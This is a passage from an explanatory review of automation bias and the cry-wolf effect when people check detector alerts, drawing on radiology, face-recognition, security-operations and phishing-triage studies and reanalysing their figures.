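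These percentages compare cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, and even an ideal analyst does worse when the detector is wrong. Accuracy over all 40 cases is therefore more informative. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the cases correctly, although they would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow about a fifth of the right ones. The very experienced radiologists rated about 71% correctly, hardly better than copying.

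In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied real software and found a milder effect. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

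Three of the radiologists, who had a year or less of experience with brain scans, gave a total of 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 without the marks, but in only 7 with them. With the marks, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from 9. Three fully qualified general radiologists shifted less, from 18 certain ratings without the marks to 14 with them, and three specialists in brain imaging were certain 19 times both with and without the marks.

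The same software raised the inexperienced readers' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. Their readiness to follow it was therefore partly reasonable, because someone who misses nearly a third of aneurysms has good reason to give a detector more weight than a specialist who misses very few.

The specialists' steadiness is encouraging, especially since the set-up encouraged readers to accept the software's marks. They saw the marks before the unmarked images, and had first been shown five examples in which the software was right. But the finding comes from three people and ten scans, and the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The difference may arise because a specialist can often tell a vessel loop from an aneurysm by following the vessel through the scan. A rating on a graded scale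 may have no such decisive check, which leaves more room for a suggestion to influence the reader.

Analysts sometimes act on an alert they don't believe. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a place the detector had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. More practice at reading scans would not prevent needless follow-ups of this kind, because a radiologist under this pressure may order a second scan even after judging the first correctly.

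### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in an easier round, where the picture showed enough to check that advice.

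This happened in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%) among the public and in 20 of 516 (3.9%) among the cadets. However, these totals appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right, when nobody could make this error. For rounds with wrong advice, the error rates estimated by the researchers' statistical model are about twice as high, at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets still made the error about half as often as the public.

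Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can hardly do a task have little reason to keep their first answer when an adviser that has had "extensive testing" disagrees. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

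Medical evidence suggests that teaching people about AI is not enough on its own. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. The cadets did, however, respond to the only information they had about the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

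Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because if the AI was right in about half of the rounds, participants would have had to reject nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. The count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

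### Why a better detector leaves errors that are harder to catch

A more accurate detector or a stricter threshold gives the analyst fewer false alerts, but the remaining ones are harder to recognise as false. In the email stream, a detector with a strict threshold no longer flags thousands of ordinary newsletters, but it still flags the few harmless messages that look most like attacks. The analyst judges emails partly by the same features as the detector, so a message the detector misclassifies is more likely than most to fool the analyst too.

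*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in face recognition. The researchers found pairs of photographs of different people that commercial algorithms would wrongly match, and grouped them by how strict a threshold each pair would pass. At the loosest group's thresholds, an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers, compared with 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million for the strictest group. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine false matches and three true ones without seeing the algorithm's decisions.

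The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest group and 21% in the strictest, so the share they accepted more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection of false matches fell by more than half, but by their own figures it fell from about 91% to 79%.

The share of false matches that volunteers accepted also depended on the algorithm. For the hardest pairs, it varied almost twofold across the four algorithms, even though they were about equally accurate. An organisation that compares algorithms only on accuracy could therefore buy one whose mistakes its staff are especially bad at noticing.

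A stricter threshold can still be the better choice. Suppose an algorithm makes a million comparisons between strangers. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these volunteers would accept about 88 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it produces 10, and they would accept about two. The reviewers do worse on the harder pairs but see far fewer of them. If an organisation measures its reviewers at the loose threshold and assumes that they will do equally well at the strict one, it will expect fewer than one false match in the million comparisons to get through, less than half the true number.

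The volunteers worked from sharp, well-lit photographs, but the researchers had chosen the most similar pairs in each group. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better, and people with poorer images to do worse. They also warn that reviewers who see the algorithm's result may be less likely to reject a false match.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed and held him for about 30 hours (Kashmir Hill, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, The New York Times, 2020). Face-recognition software had matched a grainy image from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. The police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams.

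The contractor's choice added very little evidence, although it looked independent of the software's. She was comparing the thief in the video with a man the software had selected because he resembled that thief. Anyone the software picked this way would probably have stood out from the other five.

A reliable detector may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct alerts, an analyst has little reason to examine the next one closely and little practice at recognising a wrong one. The aid's consistency may matter more here than its accuracy, because people in some of the experiments in the previous section hardly relied more on an aid that was right more often.

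### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

Frequent false alerts have the opposite result, the cry-wolf effect mentioned in the first section. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that users who lose trust in an alarm respond to it less often and more slowly.

The American retailer Target ignored a true alarm in 2013, and thieves stole its customers' card details. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives* that a $1.6 million detection system, installed a few months earlier, detected the thieves' malicious software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that switching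 it off is common, because security teams that see many false alarms don't want a machine to interrupt the business on its own.

People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Responding less often to an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable, but matching is an inefficient way to do it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises several experiments in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and then complied with it at roughly those rates.

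If one alert is worth checking, so is every other alert that looks the same, which makes matching a poor compromise even though it may feel sensible. An email analyst who matched the detector's precision of 4.3% would open about 45 of the 1,040 alerts, more or less at random, and find about two malicious emails. The team's gain would fall from $25,350 a week to about $1,100.

The same summary reports that people who can check an alarm do so more often if they know it is unreliable. People with too little information to check tend to save effort by following every alarm or ignoring them all. A high share of false alerts therefore does more harm when the analyst has no quick way to check them.

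Loss of trust only partly explains dismissed alerts. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to sort faulty products from intact ones with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They designed the task so that the students' own ability would fall between that of the two aids. The students followed the better aid too little, but they also followed the worse one, which the researchers had expected them to disregard. Telling students after each decision whether they were right improved their use of the better aid but did not stop them from following the worse one.

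Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their confidence in their own ability made no difference. This does not fit well with the theory that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is stronger. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the aid as a teammate whose opinion should always be given some weight. That would fit the earlier finding that people seem to adjust too little to how good an aid is.

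### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Axelsson predicted that security officers would learn to ignore an alarm that was nearly always false, but he had no direct evidence from intrusion detection. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, tested part of the idea on 51 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 simulated alerts to a senior analyst. The alerts were for "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Harmless explanations included a mobile phone or a private network that disguised the user's location. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and nearly all were false for the other.

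Roden counts 48 of the second group's 50 alerts as false, or 96%. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* seems to analyse the same sessions, since the group sizes and average times are identical, but it counts only 43 false alerts, or 86%. The recount reverses which group recognised a larger share of the true alerts. By Roden's count, the second group, which had more false alerts, recognised 98% of the true ones, compared with 84% in the other group. But the second group had only two true alerts, and Roden had deliberately made one obvious. By the later count it had seven, and recognised 69% of them on average, compared with 78% in the other group. The median participant did about equally well in both groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

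Roden suggested that seeing many false alerts might sharpen analysts' sense of what is abnormal. Two true alerts, one of them obvious, are too few to support this idea. The later analysis is compatible with either no effect on detection or a moderate loss.

Participants' escalations were clearly less precise in the 86% group. In the later analysis, only 33% of the alerts that the median participant escalated in that group were true, compared with 80% in the 50% group. As before, most of this difference comes from the base rate. Judging from the reported averages, people in the 50% group escalated about 78% of the true alerts and 28% of the false ones. If they had escalated at the same rates on a set of 7 true and 43 false alerts, their precision would have been 31%. The 86% group escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alerts, about 23%, and both groups judged about three quarters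 of all alerts correctly.

The 86% group also took longer, at 21 seconds per alert instead of 16. People may need more time when they have seen few true alerts to compare with. But Roden reports that he mistakenly put all 20 students from one class in the 50% group, and that most of the individual volunteers, who generally took longer, ended up in the 86% group. The difference in speed may therefore be due to who was in each group.

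The experiment could not have shown analysts learning to ignore alarms, because participants had to judge every alert, finished in under an hour, and were not told which alerts had been false. An analyst at work can close an alert without reading it and has months to learn how rarely alerts matter. In an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, people did become worse at recognising malicious emails, but only when about 1 in 100 was malicious, which is close to the conditions many security teams face.

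### Analysts in working security centres

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them." In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

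Many of these alerts came from what one interviewee called "benign triggers". The detector correctly identifies a condition, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation already knows about it and has a business reason to leave it alone. Other alerts came from poor rules. One customer's furniture sales kept setting off an alarm because the product's name contained "drop table", a command that attackers use to damage databases.

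Both count as false alerts because no attack is under way, but analysts need different knowledge to handle each. An analyst needs to know the organisation to dismiss a benign trigger. In one centre, analysts investigated a surge in unusual network traffic that even the networking team at the next desks could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to them.

Interviewees also described pressure to accept doubtful alerts. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks were often afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. Some centres, however, judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Interviews reveal such pressures well, but they cannot measure how many true alerts analysts dismiss.

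In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) ran a small test of how accurately analysts judge flagged cases. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six cases from the centre's records, using their normal tools. Four cases were false alarms and two were real. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). On the two real cases, they got 19 of 24 right, wrongly dismissed the case four times and left it unanswered once.

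The analysts also had to explain each decision, which they found much harder than making it. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts recognised that a developer's activity was harmless, but only one could say why it had set off the alarm. Some admitted that the activity had just felt normal.

Judging alerts by a sense of what is normal works well when nearly all of them are false, but it gives little protection against an attack that resembles everyday activity. It also leaves colleagues with no reasoning to check. The analysts may still have judged cases well even when they explained their decisions poorly, since they had about five minutes per case and people can often recognise things they struggle to put into words.

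Experience did not guarantee good explanations. One analyst with more than ten years in information technology gave some of the weakest, while the three best performers came from quite different backgrounds. All three routinely compared several log entries with the centre's equipment database. Other analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs and the database.

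### What decides which error prevails

The studies report the following error rates for people judging alerts or suggestions. The error rates on false alerts in the intrusion-alert experiment come from the averages in the later analysis. Those for the security centre include unanswered cases.

| | Share of alerts or suggestions that were false | Errors on false ones | Errors on true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
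| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 55% | 18% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Half of the scans | 34% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, brain-imaging specialists | Half of the scans | 6% | 6% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers | 75% | 8.5% to 21% | 33% |
| Roden's participants, fewer false alerts | 50% | 28% | 22% |
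| Roden's participants, more false alerts | 86% | 23% | 31% |
| Moosmann and colleagues, security analysts | 67% | 15% | 21% |

Radiologists with little experience to weigh against the software erred mainly by accepting false alerts. The detector also gave them a specific answer or pointed to a specific place, which encourages acceptance. The face-recognition volunteers saw no verdict from the algorithm, and they rejected a third of the true matches.

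The mix of cases also affects how people judge them. Three quarters of the volunteers' pairs showed different people, and Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more inclined to answer "different". Roden's participants erred more on true alerts when most alerts were false. True alerts were far more common in both studies than in the email example, where only 4.3% are true, so the tendency to dismiss alerts is probably stronger in much real work.

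People may also need to see enough true alerts to learn what one looks like. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which some participants trained on a set of alerts that was 52% true and others on a set that was 12% true. Everyone then judged a new set. Those who had seen more true alerts in training recognised more of the true ones and accepted fewer of the false ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more willing to call an alert true.

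Even when a large share of alerts are false, analysts don't always dismiss them, because they also consider how each mistake would affect them personally. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit, or a monitoring firm that fears losing a customer, will escalate even alerts that seem false. Escalating an alert takes little effort and shifts responsibility to someone else, who then receives more false alerts and has more reason to ignore them. In the Target case, the team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis didn't act on it.

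Suppose the email team's analyst erred as often as Roden's participants did with more false alerts, recognising 69% of the malicious emails and confirming 23% of the false alerts. If every confirmed alert still led to a lockout, the team's weekly gain would become a loss of about $88,600. But Roden's participants were only deciding whether a senior colleague should look, which costs much less than locking an account. If a senior analyst checked the 260 escalated emails at $20 per review, and was as accurate as the analyst in the original example, the team would gain about $15,300 a week. That figure is probably optimistic, because an email that fooled both the detector and the first analyst is more likely than most to fool the senior analyst.

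## How a detector leads analysts to miss the cases it does not flag

The email team's detector misses 5 of the 50 malicious emails each week. An analyst who also reads the unflagged emails may catch some of those five. But in several experiments, people were worse at reading cases a detector had not flagged than they would have been without a detector.

At least four things can lead analysts to miss real cases that a detector does not flag. Real cases are very rare among the unflagged items, the detector's marks draw attention away from everything else, analysts stop searching early, and they take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

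### Rare targets

People miss rare things more often than common ones, with or without a detector. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" means the base rate). In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

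Part of the effect occurs because someone who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times in a row will sometimes press it again even when they notice the target. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) let people correct their previous answer, which reduced misses from 18.5% to 10.2% when one mammogram in 50 contained a cancer. But the same people missed only 0.7% when half of the mammograms contained one, so most of the effect remained.

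The rest seems to come from two changes in how people search. When they expect to find nothing, they stop sooner, and eye-tracking suggests that they never look at most of the rare targets they miss. They also require more evidence before they report a target. Telling people to slow down, or even making them wait before answering, has not eliminated the effect. Early stopping may not be a cause in every kind of search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects it as the cause when the objects on the screen are moving.

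Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, by Kunar's account, and far fewer when they looked for the same cancers in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in airport staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare.

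The effect is common, but a few studies found little or no sign of it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment in which changing how often chest images contained an abnormality made little difference to how well readers found it.

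A detector can make analysts more likely to miss the cases it does not flag, because it flags most of the real cases and so makes them rarer among the rest. Malicious emails are about one-ninth as common among the email team's unflagged emails as in the full stream.

### Attention goes to the mark

If a detector highlights a suspicious link in an email, the analyst may study the link and overlook a forged invoice attached to the same email. This can happen even to an analyst who knows that the detector misses things, because a highlight is hard to ignore.

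In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display pointed to some of the targets with cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. The cues helped participants find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. Participants also relied more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic, although realism doesn't make a cue more accurate.

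The unexpected target may matter most. In an earlier study of helmet-mounted displays for the US Army, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) cued half of the ordinary targets and added a nuclear device, a high-priority target with no cue. Security teams can face a similar situation when a new kind of attack arrives and their detector was built for common ones.

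Yeh (2000) reported in her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that people noticed an unexpected target near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. This suggests a trade-off. As a detector improves, it leaves fewer real cases unmarked, but analysts may become more likely to miss each one that remains. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the 2001 experiment had only 16 participants.

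### The search stops early

An analyst who has checked the marked spot may feel that the case is finished. People can also stop searching early, before any marks appear, if they know marks are coming. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched an image before they saw the computer's marks. During that first search, they looked at less of the image than people who had no computer help. The marks could not have distracted them, because none had appeared yet. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people treated the detector as a safety net.

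Incomplete searches account for many misses in ordinary radiology as well. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) reports that radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. They presumably looked near the others but either failed to recognise what they saw or decided it was harmless.

### Silence counts as clearance

An analyst can read a whole email, notice something odd, and still dismiss it, assuming the detector would have flagged a real attack. This is reliance as the first section defined it, and some reliance is rational. Drnec and colleagues note that people often accept the absence of an alarm without consciously deciding to.

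Analysts rely less on a detector after it misses something only if they notice the miss, and they seldom do. Few unflagged emails are malicious, and an analyst who doesn't recognise a malicious one learns nothing from it. Analysts who have stopped checking unflagged emails carefully will therefore see few of the misses that would give them reason to start again.

### Cancers outside the computer's marks

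Kunar and colleagues ran experiments that help to separate these causes, because some cancers appeared in images with a mark in the wrong place and others in images with no mark. The participants were lay people trained to recognise the cancers. In the first experiment with marks, 24 people each looked at 5,000 mammograms. The researchers had edited a cancer of one familiar kind into 100 of them. A red box surrounded 60 of these cancers. In another 20 images with cancer, the box was elsewhere on the breast, and the remaining 20 had no box. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box.

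A later experiment with 24 other people used four cancers and four harmless lumps, so participants knew less about what to look for. Two further groups did similar searches without boxes. The rows for all cancers and for false reports with the detector combine the published averages, weighted by the number of images of each kind.

| | One familiar cancer | Four cancers and four harmless lumps |
|---|---|---|
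| Cancers missed without a detector | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Cancers missed inside the box | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed with the box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed with no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers missed with the detector | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| False reports on clear images, without a detector | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| False reports on clear images, with the detector | 2.2% | 36% |

With one familiar cancer, participants using a detector missed two and a half times as many cancers in unboxed images as people without a detector did. They missed fewer of the cancers inside the box, but the detector did not lower the miss rate over all 100 cancers, which was 11.5% with it and 10.2% without it.

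Participants with the detector seem to have searched the unboxed images less thoroughly. They averaged 0.67 seconds to dismiss a cancer-free image without a box, while the group without a detector averaged 0.93 seconds. They also made more false reports on unboxed images (2.0% compared with 0.2%), but they should have made fewer if they had searched just as well and only demanded more evidence. Practice may explain some of their extra speed, because they saw five times as many images as the other group.

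This doesn't prove that participants took the missing box as clearance. Only about 1 in 190 unboxed images contained a cancer, compared with 1 in 50 of all images, so the rare-target effect could have made participants careless with unboxed images even if they had never thought about what the detector could do.

The later experiment gave a different order. Participants missed more cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. When there was no box, they missed slightly fewer cancers than the group without a detector. But they also reported a lump in 36% of the images that had none, compared with 13% for that group, and people who say "yes" more often will find more cancers by chance. Judging from the averages, their d′ for telling unboxed cancers from clear images was about 1.4, compared with 2.0 for the group without a detector, so they were worse at the task even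 though they missed fewer of these cancers.

The box also made people less likely to recognise a cancer outside it, even after they had noticed the lump. They correctly judged 60% of these lumps to be cancerous, compared with 74% when there was no box.

Different people did the task with and without a detector, and they spent a second or two on each image, far less than a radiologist would. Kunar and colleagues mention a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues suggesting that marks may reduce radiologists' detection of cancers in unmarked areas, but only a few radiologists took part, and cancers were common. The laboratory results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in a clinic.

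### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested professionals on emails much like those in the running example. It measured how the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent, a program sold by Microsoft, affects analysts' speed and accuracy. The program examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, judges each one malicious or not malicious, and explains why. It also closes the emails it judges harmless (automatic clearing), so analysts see only the others.

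The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. Each of 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft judged a queue of 25 emails, using screenshots, the text of the email, a list of its links and similar files. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and was told nothing about AI. A second group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had labeled malicious listed first. A third group of 59 saw emails ordered the same way, but saw no verdicts and did not know that software had arranged the queue.

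The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono's team planted false verdicts to see how analysts would handle them. Each queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four attacks and 19 harmless emails), one attack labeled harmless, and one harmless email labeled malicious. The team gave each false verdict a plausible explanation. For an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message, for example, it used the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. With these errors, the agent's detection rate and precision were both 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples.

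All the analysts judged all 25 emails. The table gives their errors as shares of the emails of each kind.

| | Analysts shown the verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, verdict "malicious": analyst missed it | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Attack, verdict "not malicious": analyst missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, verdict "not malicious": analyst called it malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
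| Harmless, verdict "malicious": analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict raised the miss rate from 17% to 46%. Each analyst saw only one such email, so roughly 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with 9 of 52. The number of decisions is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

The same deference also prevented errors. Analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly labelled 14% of the correctly cleared emails as attacks, compared with 35% in the control group. Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. On the 20 emails the agent had cleared, following it more closely gained an analyst about 4.0 points on the harmless emails and lost about 1.2 on the one attack. By that scoring, these analysts were right to defer and may have deferred too little. Assuming the usual normal distributions,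 an analyst with the control group's skill who aimed only for points would have missed about 70% of the attacks the agent had cleared.

Bono concludes from the last row of the table that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, and adds that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The increase from 48% to 54% is not statistically significant, but the trial was small, with one such email per analyst, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The trial also does not firmly show that wrong "not malicious" verdicts mislead analysts more than wrong "malicious" ones. The two increases differ by 23 points, but the uncertainty in that difference is nearly as large. Analysts accepted more than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, but analysts without the agent found those emails nearly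 as suspicious.

### What else could explain the misses

Microsoft ran the trial and sells the agent, and the result supports the way the product already works. But Bono reports the figures, including the misses the agent caused, in enough detail for others to test his conclusions.

Bono also gave the analysts a reason to defer to the agent by telling them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Both figures were correct for the queue, but people who have to discover a detector's accuracy for themselves might behave differently. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, ranging from $35 for anyone who made an honest effort to $85 for the best tenth. This gave analysts another reason not to spend long on an email the agent had cleared.

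The comparison also mixes the effect of the verdict with the effect of the email's place in the queue. Analysts who saw verdicts always met the wrongly cleared attack after the first five emails, nearly all of which were attacks. After those five, only one email in 20 was malicious. In the control group, the same kind of attack could come anywhere in the queue, and one email in five was malicious throughout. Tiredness, or the sudden rarity of attacks, could have caused some of the extra misses even if analysts had ignored the verdicts.

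The third group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its miss rate could have shown whether the verdicts or the order caused the extra misses. If its analysts had missed about 17% of the wrongly cleared attacks, that would mean the verdicts were the cause, while a rate near 46% would suggest the order was. Bono used this group to analyse productivity but did not report its miss rate on these emails.

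### Where the productivity gain comes from

Bono estimated how many attacks per minute analysts would find if they read only the emails that the agent called malicious. They would find 6.5 times as many as the control group if 12% of reported emails were malicious and the agent made no mistakes, as with the original 93 emails. They would find 3.1 times as many if 20% were malicious and the agent's precision and detection rate were both 80%.

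In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to queue handling, which saves analysts from reading emails the agent has cleared, and the other 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. He separated the two effects by calculating how productive the third group, which saw neither verdicts nor explanations, would have been if it had read only the flagged emails.

The queue matters so much because it concentrates attacks. In the first case, analysts who read only flagged emails see nothing but attacks, so attacks are about 8.5 times as common in their queue as in the control group's. In the second, 80% of the emails they read are attacks instead of 20%, a fourfold increase. The productivity gain is about three quarters of this increase in both cases, probably because malicious emails take longer to judge. Another equally accurate detector could produce most of the gain without giving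 explanations.

Attacks found per minute also leaves out the attacks nobody reads. With automatic clearing and an agent that is right 80% of the time, the combined detection rate was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points (p = 0.497) and concludes from the lack of statistical significance that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. But he had set out to ask whether the detection rate would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way, and a statistically uncertain loss of 4 points does not show that it did.

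### Testing the case for automatic clearing

Bono argues that analysts should not read the emails the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with the agent and their time is better spent elsewhere. His figures let us check what reading those emails would achieve.

In Microsoft's sample from live operations, 11.88% of reported emails were malicious. At that rate, 1,000 reported emails include about 119 attacks. An agent with 80% precision and an 80% detection rate flags about 95 of them. It marks 881 emails as harmless, including the other 24 attacks. The table applies the error rates from the trial to three ways of working.

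| | Analyst time | Attacks found, of 118.8 | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything without the agent | 39 hours | 97.7 | 311 |
| Read everything, with the verdicts shown | 32 hours | 96.5 | 133 |
| Read only the flagged emails | About 6 hours | 83.6 | 13 |

The times are based on the assumption that Bono's figures are in minutes, although he labels them as seconds. An analyst could hardly open a folder of files and judge an email in two seconds. At two minutes per email, a queue of 25 would take a plausible 50 minutes.

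Analysts who read every email with the agent's verdicts in view find almost as many attacks as analysts who work without the agent, and they mistake fewer than half as many harmless emails for attacks. The agent therefore does them little harm overall, despite their deference to its wrong verdicts. Whether analysts should read the cleared emails as well as the flagged ones remains an open question.

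Analysts would need about 26 hours to read the 881 cleared emails, at 1.8 minutes each, and would catch about 13 of the 24 attacks among them, whereas automatic clearing catches none. Analysts agree with the agent too often, but they still recognise more than half of the attacks it misses, so Bono's claim that there is little benefit in showing them these emails is too strong. However, each attack found this way takes about two hours of reading, compared with about four minutes for an attack among the flagged emails, and for each one they find, analysts also mistake about nine legitimate emails for attacks.

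The figure of 13 is probably too high as well. The planted errors were attacks that the agent had recognised, whereas the attacks it really misses are likely to look more harmless to both people and software. Only one in 37 of the cleared emails would be an attack, compared with one in 20 in the trial, so the rare-target effect should be stronger. The trial also lasted under an hour, while an analyst would need more than three working days to get through 881 emails.

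Whether analysts should read the cleared emails depends on the prices. At the email team's original prices, reading them would save about $12,800 but waste about $60,000 on lockouts alone if every email that an analyst called malicious led to a lockout. If a senior analyst checked those emails first, on the terms used in the previous section, the team would gain about $3,300, or lose about $2,400 if analysts caught only half as many attacks as the trial suggests. Bono's advice is reasonable at these prices, though mainly because analysts so rarely find an attack when they review a cleared email. If stopping an attack were worth $10,000 instead of $1,000, the team should read the cleared emails even if analysts caught only half as many attacks.

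A third option is for analysts to read the cleared emails without seeing the verdicts. At the control group's error rates, they would catch about 20 of the 24 attacks instead of 13, but would need about 35 hours and would report about 300 harmless emails as attacks. Hiding the verdicts would stop them from influencing analysts, but analysts would probably still catch fewer than 20 in practice, because attacks are much rarer among the cleared emails than in the control group's queue.

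## Arranging the review so that analysts still judge for themselves

Hiding a detector's verdicts from analysts keeps the false ones from misleading them but also removes the help they would get from the correct ones. Most teams want to keep some of that help, so they show the verdict later, show how doubtful it is, withhold it when it is likely to be wrong, or add a second checker. Each of these changes reduces one kind of error, but most of them take more time or increase another kind.

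### When to show the detector's view

Marks shown with an image can draw attention away from the rest of it. One remedy is for analysts to judge the image before seeing the marks. American regulators require this order for software that marks mammograms.

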